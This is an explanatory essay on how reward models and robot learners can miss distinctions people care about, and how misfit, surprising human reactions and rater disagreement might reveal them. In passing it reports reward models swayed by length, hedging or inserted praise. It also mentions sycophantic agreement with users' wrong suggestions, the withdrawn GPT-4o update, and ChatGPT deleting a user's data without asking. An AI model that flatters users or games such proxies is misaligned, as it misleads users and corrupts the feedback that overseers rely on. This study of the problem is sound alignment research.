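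Situational confidence falls just as slowly. Suppose the assistant puts all its weight on brevity. If the discreet draft is the short one in all ten situations, the assistant's best estimate of β is the highest value it considers. The estimate is 2.8 when that holds in nine situations, 1.9 in eight and 1.2 in seven, and it reaches zero only at five. A user who wants short messages but slips one time in ten would also produce an estimate of 2.8. The assistant's features record the same choices for both users, so no threshold on β can separate them.

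### The coffee cup and the laptop

Bobu and colleagues encountered this problem when people, starting from a different position, kept the coffee cup away from their bodies. The robot again had a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from a person.

Some of the paths that avoided the person also kept well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high situational confidence that the path was meant only to avoid the laptop. Other people, following the same instruction, took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. Given one of those paths, the robot spread its probability evenly over all the weights and concentrated it on the lowest values of β, which is the correct response when a feature is missing.

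With all 12 demonstrations pooled, confidence was lower than if people had really been avoiding the laptop, but laptop avoidance still ranked as the most likely explanation. Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation, but they defend the method by arguing that the robot either performs the task using another feature or detects that it has not understood. Relying on the other feature works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop to the far side of the table, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops may carry hot coffee past the person's chest.

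Pooling helped here because some people happened to take a route that separated the two features. If all 12 had gone around the laptop, additional demonstrations would have made the robot more confident in the wrong answer. A moderate pooled estimate of β is also hard to interpret, because either a few people's careless demonstrations or a partly masked missing feature could have lowered it.

Bobu and colleagues say that more work is needed on how a robot should ask for varied input. A robot can't deliberately vary a feature it doesn't have, but it can vary the one it relies on by asking for another demonstration with the laptop somewhere else. If people's paths don't change when the laptop moves, they probably didn't care about the laptop.

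### Extra features make action safer and detection harder

If a brevity feature can hide the absence of a confidentiality feature, adding more features seems to have drawbacks as well as benefits. Milli and colleagues conclude from their simulations that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer hypothesis space makes a missing feature harder to detect.

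The two findings concern different situations. Milli and colleagues added superfluous features to a list that already contained every relevant one, and they drew all the feature values independently at random, so no feature could stand in for another. In this setup, a robot that receives enough orders learns to give the superfluous features almost no weight. Bobu and colleagues are worried about a list that is long but incomplete.

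Both results have the same mechanism. Extra features let a robot justify more of a person's orders, so the robot obeys more often and a detector that looks for unjustified orders finds fewer of them. When the assistant gains a feature for brevity, the order to send the discreet draft is no longer dominated. The assistant correctly obeys, but the evidence that something is missing disappears. The gap causes problems later, when the assistant has to choose a reply without an order.

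Adding features is still sensible, because one of them may be the missing one. But if the detector then flags nothing, the designer can't conclude that the list is complete. Bobu and colleagues make the related point that no model is guaranteed to cover everything, and that a robot that keeps enlarging its hypothesis space to fit each new input may overfit the latest observations.

### Length, format and tone in reward models

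A neural reward model can respond to any feature of a text that helps predict which reply people chose, including length, format and tone. The model trained on its scores learns to write replies that score higher, and this pressure can weaken the correlation between a proxy feature and whatever it stood for.

Suppose that, among the assistant's thousand disclosures, 90% of the messages that would break a confidence are long, but only 5% of the others are. An assistant that takes length into account then predicts an objection to 62% of long messages and 6% of short ones, and both figures are correct on average. If it withholds messages that would probably cause an objection, it holds back all 135 long messages, including 45 harmless ones, and still sends the ten short messages that break a confidence. Grouping loss, the part of the error that comes from lumping unlike cases together, falls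 by more than half.

| Features the assistant uses | Predicted chance of an objection | Grouping loss | Confidences broken | Harmless messages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and usefulness | 13.5% | 0.065 | 100 | 0 |
| Truth, usefulness and length | 62% if long, 6% if short | 0.029 | 10 | 45 |
| The same, once it shortens every message | 6% | 0.065 | 100 | 0 |

The last row covers the case where the assistant can edit its messages as well as withhold them. Shortening a long message lowers the predicted chance of an objection from 62% to 6%, so the assistant shortens its messages and sends all of them. It again breaks a hundred confidences, and it predicts fewer than half of the 135 objections it will get.

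Reward models do rely on stand-ins like this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that led a standard leaderboard. For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually did so when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were still affected by length but in the opposite direction, giving correct answers lower scores for being long.

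Tone had a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. On questions they had answered correctly by themselves, the models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

Relying on length does not prove that a distinction is missing. A reward model may have good features for correctness and still give length some weight, in which case the fault is a badly weighted feature. Fein and colleagues provide some evidence on this. When they removed the direction in each model's activations that tracked length, average accuracy on a broad benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the models had other ways of telling good replies from bad. Removing the direction for agreement with the user, however, made the models less accurate when the user was right or caused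 other problems, which suggests that the direction also carried information the models needed. That is closer to masking, although it could also mean that a single direction is too crude to isolate agreement.

Suppressing one stand-in for quality may only make a reward model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that reward models typically depend on several correlated spurious features that each carry some real information about quality. It names flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. It also cites a 2025 result in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

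Small changes of wording can expose these dependencies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes rewrites that keep the meaning of two replies but reverse which one the model prefers. One method adds a sentence to the worse reply calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one. The paraphrasing attack searches for wording that reverses the preference, so a success shows that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of how often ordinary text would trigger it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added an irrelevant prefix to 30% of replies, both good and bad. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data.

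An automatic search for stand-ins is also limited to a fixed set of concepts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface features that predict the preferred reply in a benchmark. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest features involved things like length and formatting. In another, none of 95 candidates held up, and the paper acknowledges that the search cannot determine whether that part has no surface signal or has one the program cannot express.

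### What misfit looks like in a reward model

A large network can fit most of the feedback it was trained on, so the place to look for misfit is judgments it has not seen. If the network is missing a distinction, its errors on those judgments should cluster in cases where the stand-in and the missing feature disagree.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes such cases by design. In its easy pairs the better reply also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse reply does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a reward model that scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 42.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining to counter length alone reversed the pattern, to 46.3% on easy pairs and 72.0% on hard ones, and lowered the model's score on a separate benchmark by more than nine points. This was a single run, but the result fits the overcorrection Fein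 and colleagues found.

Finding a cluster without such a benchmark is harder, because someone has to sort the errors by the right property. Sorting the assistant's disclosures by length reveals nothing, because the assistant predicts objections to 62% of long messages and 62% of them draw one. RM-Bench could test for style because style was already a suspected source of error.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used clustered errors to decide what data to collect. They found the pairs their reward model got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each, and had language models label these with the help of human examples. They judged similarity by the conversation and by a language model's description of the task and of what a good reply should contain. This is a good way to strengthen a feature the model has learned poorly. But if the description leaves out the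 distinction that caused the errors, the retrieved pairs may not involve it.

The other symptom is accuracy that stops improving before it reaches the level that people's own consistency would allow. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues scored 93.7% on the best-known benchmark of the time and 70.6% on a set of real human preferences. Whether the second score is a stall depends on how often people agree about those same pairs. If 70% of people prefer reply A, a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no model can do better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) expresses the same limit as a squared error. If a fraction p of people prefer one reply, a single model that always sides with the majority has an error of at least the smaller of p² and (1 − p)².

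*IsoVRBench* (2026) compares reward models that score videos with human judges. On two kinds of edit that reuse frames, the median accuracy of nine reward models was 39.8% and 47.7%, while people judging a sample of the same pairs reached 93% and 100%. The differences were clearly visible to people, but most of the models missed them. In a different task in the same paper, people comparing the output of three video generators agreed with one another only 59.4% of the time, so a reward model with 60% accuracy on that task might have nothing left to learn.

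The rate at which two people agree is also a slightly low standard for a model. If nine people in ten prefer A, two people chosen at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time. A model that matches the human rate of 82% can therefore still be missing something.

### Ensembles that share an omission

Engineers often train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works when the models make different mistakes, but if they all lack the same distinction, there is no reason to expect them to disagree about it.

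Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this. Leaving aside constant offsets, write each judge's score for a reply as

score = q + e,

where q is the reply's true quality and e is that judge's error. Now add any amount h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, and so does every measure of disagreement computed from them. Let h be the harm of breaking a confidence. The scores are then equally compatible with a world in which people mind and one in which they don't, so the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the omission, however many judges there are.

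Shared errors also make an ensemble less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. Noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel, while any omission it shares with the panel goes undetected.

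Many ensembles share a base model as well as training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on top of one language model and reports meaningful disagreement among them. But each reward model had only 2,048 trainable parameters and was a different weighting of the same features, so none of the ten could detect a difference that those features don't capture. Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 open reward models on a leading benchmark had the same base model or very similar training data.

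Disagreement can still give an indirect clue. Suppose one reward model has learned to use brevity in place of confidentiality and another has learned to use a guarded tone. They give similar scores to short, guarded messages but different scores to short, chatty ones. Neither has the right concept, but their disagreement identifies cases where a person's judgment would be informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines a training method that discards the replies on which its AI judges disagree most, and cautions that this may remove cases where one judge correctly detected a safety problem the others missed.

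The best evidence for disagreement as a signal comes from *Wrong Together* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate how people would respond. It measured how well disagreement between models separated wrong estimates of a difference from right ones. The score was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when each model came from a different family. This doesn't contradict the proof, since models can share some errors and differ on others. Sending the most disputed estimates to people reduced the share that human data contradicted. But about half of the estimates the models still answered remained unresolved wherever the researchers set the threshold, so low disagreement did not guarantee that an estimate was right.

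## Human reactions the model failed to predict

The second proposed sign of a missing distinction is a human reaction that the system failed to predict, such as the aunt's fury when she learns that the cousin knows about her hospital stay.

An error in predicting people's reactions is stronger evidence of a missing distinction than disapproval alone. Suppose the user asks the assistant to turn down a nephew's request for a loan. The assistant predicts with 90% probability that he will be annoyed, and he is. His annoyance reveals little about the assistant's concepts, because they led it to expect that reaction. Suppose instead that the assistant can't find the name of the hospital, so it sends the cousin the discreet draft, which it scores at zero. It predicts a 3% chance that anyone will be grateful, but the aunt writes to thank the user for keeping her news quiet. Although nobody has complained,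 her thanks are evidence of something valuable that truth and usefulness don't capture.

### Surprise in bits

The usual measure of how unexpected a reaction is comes from information theory:

surprise = −log₂ p(reaction),

where p is the probability that the system gave the reaction beforehand. A reaction predicted at 50% carries one bit of surprise, one predicted at 25% carries two, and a one-in-a-thousand reaction carries about ten. The surprise of independent reactions adds up. The system has to fix the categories in advance, for example thanks, indifference and objection, because the exact wording of almost any message is extremely improbable.

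| Reaction | Predicted probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The nephew is annoyed | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Nobody objects to a disclosure | 86.5% | 0.2 bits |
| Somebody objects to a disclosure | 13.5% | 2.9 bits |
| The aunt is grateful for the discreet reply | 3% | 5.1 bits |

A single objection carries only 2.9 bits of surprise, so it hardly stands out. The average over many disclosures is 0.57 bits, exactly what a well-calibrated assistant expects, so it doesn't reveal the missing distinction either. An assistant that could tell news shared in confidence from other news would average 0.30 bits, but nothing in the two-feature assistant's record shows that this lower average is possible.

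The evidence therefore has to come from a pattern, and the record has to include the detail that reveals it. Suppose the record also names the person each piece of news came from. Twenty disclosures came from the aunt, and 12 drew objections, where the assistant expected two or three. If its estimate were right, the chance of 12 or more objections would be about one in 630,000, or 19 bits. Someone who sorts the record in 500 different ways can expect to find a one-in-500 coincidence, but a result this improbable would still be unlikely to appear by chance in that many attempts.

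To use this signal, a system has to record its prediction before the reaction arrives, since almost any reaction seems explicable afterwards. It then has to observe the reaction and have some way to link it to its cause, because the person may be reacting to something else.

### OpenAI's search for worsening mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the model had failed its users. The search covered users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Reasoning models first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and quoted evidence for their diagnosis. Finally, they grouped the diagnoses by theme.

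Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In some of them, users described the problem outright; in others, only their tone changed; and in a few, they apparently noticed nothing wrong.

In a separate test, the judges scored the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. GPT-5 matched human experts' severity scores more closely and found more of the real problems than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which in turn did better than o1 on both measures. However, failures were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the judges' flags in real use.

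A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup. The user ran it and reported, surprised and annoyed, that all their data was gone. Without that report, the fault would have been hard to find. In another case, ChatGPT ended almost every message for eight turns in a row with the same offer to take the next step, instead of taking it. The user eventually told it to stop.

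Sheahan calls a third case a fortunate catch. A user wanted help rewriting a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the conversation because the message mentioned the writer's distress, which counted as a sign that the user's mood was getting worse.

The search detects declines in mood, including predictable ones. A user who asks for help with a eulogy may become sadder with every reply, and the search would flag the conversation even though this is expected. It would also miss the aunt's unexpected thanks. To measure surprise instead, OpenAI could have a model predict each user's reaction before seeing it, and have the judges examine the largest errors, whether the reaction was better or worse than predicted.

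Sheahan doesn't say how often ordinary conversations violate the Model Spec, so what "twice as likely" means in practice depends on the rate we assume. Suppose sentiment worsens in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 5% of the other 9,500 contain a violation. Then 10% of the 500 contain one, which is 50 conversations, compared with 475 among the rest. Filtering for worsening sentiment would find fewer than a tenth of the conversations with violations, and 90% of the conversations it flagged would contain none. If the rate were 1%, 98% of the flagged conversations would contain none. Most of them would contain a violation only if the rate were above 25%.

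After the mood filter, the judges read the 450 and can discard many of them. But they rely on their own concepts to decide what counts as a fault, so a judge that lacks the same distinction as ChatGPT may blame the user's mood on something else or find nothing wrong.

Most of the published cases involve distinctions that OpenAI had already written down. Sheahan lists seven cases. Four break the Model Spec, one is a minor violation, one is borderline, and the seventh, the gift-card message, probably breaks only OpenAI's separate rules for users. In the macro case, ChatGPT made a wrong assumption about what the user meant, and nothing suggests that it lacked the idea that losing data is bad. The Model Spec already includes an instruction to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

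The repeated offers are closer to a missing distinction. Each offer is harmless by itself, so an evaluation that scores one message at a time rates the eighth the same as the first, although the user minds the eighth much more. However, the Model Spec does have a rule against redundant text.

The method can find faults that nobody listed in advance, because users may react to anything, whereas a conventional test finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. The judges also reproduced known differences between OpenAI's models without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but that a larger share of its faults involved tone. Sheahan argues that starting from the effect on users can expose gaps in the Model Spec, and the gift-card case gives this some support. The evidence would be stronger if a cluster of complaints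 led OpenAI to write a new rule.

Searching for worsening mood can also miss harm that people enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were well below average when judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but still above average when beliefs had been. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing. Such ratings were part of the training reward for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI's search does not use sentiment as a training target, which matters because a model trained on it could learn to avoid provoking reactions.

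### Dissatisfaction in the user's next message

A system can compare a person's reaction with its prediction only if it recognises the reaction, which is difficult in text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested how well different methods could identify user messages that came immediately after a dissatisfying reply. It used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and 17.8% of the messages followed such a reply. Methods were scored on average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The best methods scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, compared with 17.8% for guessing.

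Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8%. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and answered ChatGPT's attempt with only "SHORTER". The word is hard to interpret alone, but it clearly differs from the earlier request. Comparing consecutive messages comes close to measuring surprise, because it treats the user's last message as a crude prediction of the next.

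However, the reactions may not have added much. A small language model given only ChatGPT's reply scored 32.0%. GPT-5.1 did worse when given both the reply and the user's follow-up message, and Saito and colleagues suggest it may have misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed most of the feedback in users' messages. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations by whether it contained feedback on the previous reply. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the model was missing reactions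 that people could see. Positive feedback was rare, and some of it praised replies to requests that should have been refused, so unexpected thanks need investigating as much as complaints do.

### Faces, speech and robots' mistakes

Robots can also learn from people's facial reactions. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the faces of people watching a computer-controlled agent do a task badly. The network could then use recorded reactions to rank events in the task by reward, and live reactions helped the agent improve.

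Later studies have mostly tried to detect mistakes. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, define a robot error as a mismatch between what a person expects and what the robot does. So the surprise in these studies is the person's. The robot doesn't explicitly predict how people will react, although its detector in effect relies on them not reacting much when a task goes well.

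In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, then made the arm drop a box. On average, people's faces changed about half a second after the drop. A detector that tracked small facial movements took about 3.25 seconds to register the error. It missed no errors but raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. These detector results exclude two people who showed no reaction and two who reacted strongly even to normal movements.

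With five new people and a different task, the detector took about six seconds. Over 15 trials with one error each, it missed four errors and raised six false alarms, so 11 of its 17 alarms were correct. A robot in normal use would make mistakes less often. If one trial in ten contained an error and the false alarm rate stayed the same, about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

All the false alarms were reactions to something else the robot did. Some people reacted when it put an object in the right place, and others were relieved when it worked properly after an error. An error detector should ignore these reactions, but some would be useful in a test of surprise because they show that a person cared about an outcome the robot treated as routine.

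A robot can reduce false alarms by checking with the person. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that pauses when someone's face or speech suggests a mistake and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" It does this only if it is moving or has moved within the last three seconds. If the person says nothing is wrong, the face detector becomes less sensitive for a while.

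Half of the 28 participants worked with a version of the robot that relied entirely on spoken error reports. The version that also watched for reactions caught every error people said they had noticed, in both an assembly task and a packing task. Facial and spoken reactions accounted for 38.5% of its detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task. The rest came from deliberate reports, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how many errors the robot would have caught from reactions alone. In the assembly task, it detected errors after an average of 7.70 seconds from reactions and 9.77 seconds from reports. In the packing task, the difference was not significant. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and hadn't planned to report it until the robot asked.

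People don't always show that they have noticed a mistake. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 recorded conversations in which a robot explained recipes. The script included social mistakes, such as interrupting, making irrelevant comments or giving too much information. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The best model scored 0.48 at detecting these mistakes from people's faces, where 0.5 is chance. A model of the same design scored 0.78 on short clips with obvious expressions of confusion, so the design could recognise clear expressions.

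Human observers did little better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound, and on average they recognised 50% of the mistakes and 59% of the mistake-free exchanges. They agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. The button presses show that the people in the recordings had noticed the mistakes, but little of this was visible to others. Janssens and colleagues point out that having a button may have made people less inclined to react in other ways, and that the mistakes had no immediate consequences for them. Still, these mistakes resemble the assistant's indiscretions more than a dropped box does, because they break a social expectation without visibly damaging anything.

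In public, people often reacted to a robot's errors, but their reactions were hard to interpret. Stiber and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to 42 of them. But the researchers who coded the videos knew when each error had happened, so an automatic detector would probably find fewer reactions. Reaction times averaged 18.81 seconds and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds.

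Smiles were little help in finding errors. People smiled in response to 60% of the errors, but they also smiled in 62% of the interactions at moments when there was no error. They grimaced at 21% of the errors and never grimaced otherwise. A grimace is therefore much better evidence of an error, but a detector that relied on grimaces alone would miss about four out of five errors.

Detectors also have trouble with people they have not seen before. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition using webcam recordings of people who watched videos of robots and humans, most of which showed a failure. The organisers' own model had to tell from a person's face whether the video showed a failure, and on nine new people its balanced accuracy was 0.504, where guessing scores 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and all beat the organisers' models in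 at least one part of the competition. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that models can detect repeated errors from the reactions of people they have already seen, but did not test them on entirely new people. The 2022 detector became 0.74 seconds faster after training on one trial from each person. As with Saito and colleagues' text messages, a reaction may be easier to recognise when the system knows how that person usually behaves.

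People's comments can help link a reaction to its cause. Groups using the coffee robot said something informative about 22 of the 23 errors they saw, such as what had gone wrong or why. People using it alone did so for three of 20. But groups also spoke about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1 for people alone, so a system would have more to filter out. Some comments came when nothing had gone wrong. Three of the seven people who returned to the robot reacted when it got something right that it had previously got wrong, and one remarked, "oh it worked this time".

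Some people also thought the robot had made an error when it did something its developers intended, such as gripping a cup tightly or taking two cups at once. The tight grip helped it pick up cups more reliably, and the second cup kept a full one from being too hot to hold. These people may not have known the reasons, or they may have cared about something the developers hadn't considered. A detector trained on the developers' list of errors would learn to treat their reactions as false alarms in either case.

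## Unexplained disagreement among human evaluators

People who judge the same case often disagree, and a system that lacks the relevant distinction can't tell why. Suppose a panel of raters says whether they object to each of the assistant's disclosures, one in ten of which breaks a confidence. Half of the raters care about confidences and object to 90% of the disclosures that break one. The other half think families should share their news and object to only 5% of those disclosures. Both groups object to 5% of the rest. Two raters chosen at random then disagree about 50% of the time on a disclosure that breaks a confidence and 9.5% of the time on any other. Truth and usefulness don't explain this difference.

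If every rater cares about confidences, two of them disagree on only 18% of the disclosures that break one, because nearly everybody objects. Disagreement is therefore a strong sign of a missing distinction when people are divided over its importance, and a weak one when they all draw it. (In that case, the raters agree more often than the assistant predicts, which is a clue of a different kind.)

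Even a strong signal is hard to see with few raters per case. In the divided panel, three raters split two to one on 75% of the broken confidences and 14% of the other disclosures. The other disclosures are nine times as common, so only 37% of the split votes involve a broken confidence. With ten raters per case, at least three object to 93% of the broken confidences and 1% of the others, so 90% of the cases with three or more objections involve a broken confidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, used three annotators per post. It acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from a real difference in standards or from one annotator misreading the post.

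### Facts about the case and facts about the evaluator

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave this problem a formal treatment. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is what the model receives about the option and z is the hidden context that influences only the evaluator. An evaluator with context z picks whichever option has the higher u, and chooses at random if the two are equal. The model sees only the average over all the contexts:

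p(a over b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting half.

One example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users badly need to hear about it. The model is trained without information about who gave which rating, so it learns to leave the grant out.

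Hidden context is broad enough to include the evaluator's identity, the instructions they followed, the day of the week and even random errors of judgment. Only an unseen fact about the case can make a system miss a distinction between cases, so unseen facts about the evaluator are a different problem. The assistant with the divided panel has both problems, because it doesn't know which news was shared in confidence or which raters care about that.

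| What the assistant knows | Predicted chance of an objection | Average squared error | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 9.25% | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| Which raters care | 13.5% for those who care, 5% for the others | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| Which news came in confidence | 47.5% for a confidence, 5% for other news | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Both facts | 90% if the news came in confidence and the rater cares, otherwise 5% | 0.050 | 0 |

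Knowing who the rater is removes only about 5% of the grouping loss, because it tells the assistant that some people object more often but not what they object to. Knowing which news was shared in confidence removes 47%, and the assistant can then identify the cases that divide raters, though it still can't predict any one rater's answer.

Some facts are about both the evaluator and the case. When a student rates replies to her own question, her family's income is a fact about the evaluator, and it is also part of the case because it affects which reply is good for her.

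### Standard training ranks options by Borda count

A reward model gives each reply a single score, so training has to merge the different contexts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count, which takes its name from the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. In their version, the Borda count of an option is the average share of comparisons it wins against all the options in the set A:

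BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a over b).

The sum includes a comparison of the option with itself, which counts as half a win. The theorem is that a gets a higher learned score than b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). This is because training under the noisy-choice formula adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option with more wins needs a higher score to match.

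For example, suppose 60% of raters don't mind breaking the aunt's confidence and rank the three drafts to the cousin, from best to worst, as accurate, discreet, garbled. The other 40% do mind and rank them discreet, garbled, accurate. They prefer the garbled draft to the accurate one because it at least gets the hospital and the day wrong.

| Draft | Against accurate | Against discreet | Against garbled | Borda count |
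|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Discreet | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Garbled | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The accurate draft beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the discreet draft gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this weakness of the Borda count, in which a Condorcet winner, an option that wins every head-to-head contest, can still lose overall. The outcome also depends on which bad options are in the dataset, since the accurate draft would come first if the garbled one were removed.

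Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the discreet draft least, the accurate draft would come first. Some of the disagreement in a dataset could therefore be tactical.

The best-fitting scores imply that 58% of raters prefer the discreet draft to the accurate one, when only 40% do. The test with free scores would detect this misfit, but it wouldn't show why the raters disagree.

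Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. Raters split evenly between them. They would also split evenly if the second option were worth 1 to half of the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons, however many there are. They also show that the ranking is correct when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. A missing distinction usually violates this condition. Secrecy, for example, affects the value of some disclosures and not others.

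The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a separate score for every option. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, a real reward model is trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and uses one function for many prompts, which obscures the underlying voting rule. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how hidden context can distort a reward model than for predicting any particular score.

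### Predicting a spread of scores

A model with one score per reply can express disagreement only by scoring two replies almost equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and calculates the probability of a choice as

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

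where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents variation between contexts and not a shortage of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they adapt a statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The numerator of r² is the variance of the mean scores across options, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within an option. If these are 4 and 1, r² is 0.8, and the method attributes the remaining 0.2 of the variation to hidden context.

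Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered a was worth a in every context if a was below 0.8. If a was 0.8 or higher, the option was worth 2a in half of the contexts and nothing in the rest, so its average value was still a. Standard training closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4. The distributional model gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8, where hidden context affects value. Calculated from the true values, r² would be about 0.34, although hidden context affects only a fifth of the options.

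The next experiment used comparisons of chatbot replies that Anthropic had collected. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. A model trained on both parts doesn't receive the criterion used for each comparison, so the criterion is hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
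| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower r² for the combined data. However, to get a clean test, the researchers had to strengthen the hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. In the original data, the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden fact was also about how the evaluator judged, not about the case, so the experiment doesn't show that r² can detect a missing distinction in the narrower sense.

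r² has no natural threshold either. A value of 0.53 meant mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. Random errors also lower r², because the method counts them as hidden context. Even when GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. A team needs cleaner data of the same kind for comparison, which it may not have.

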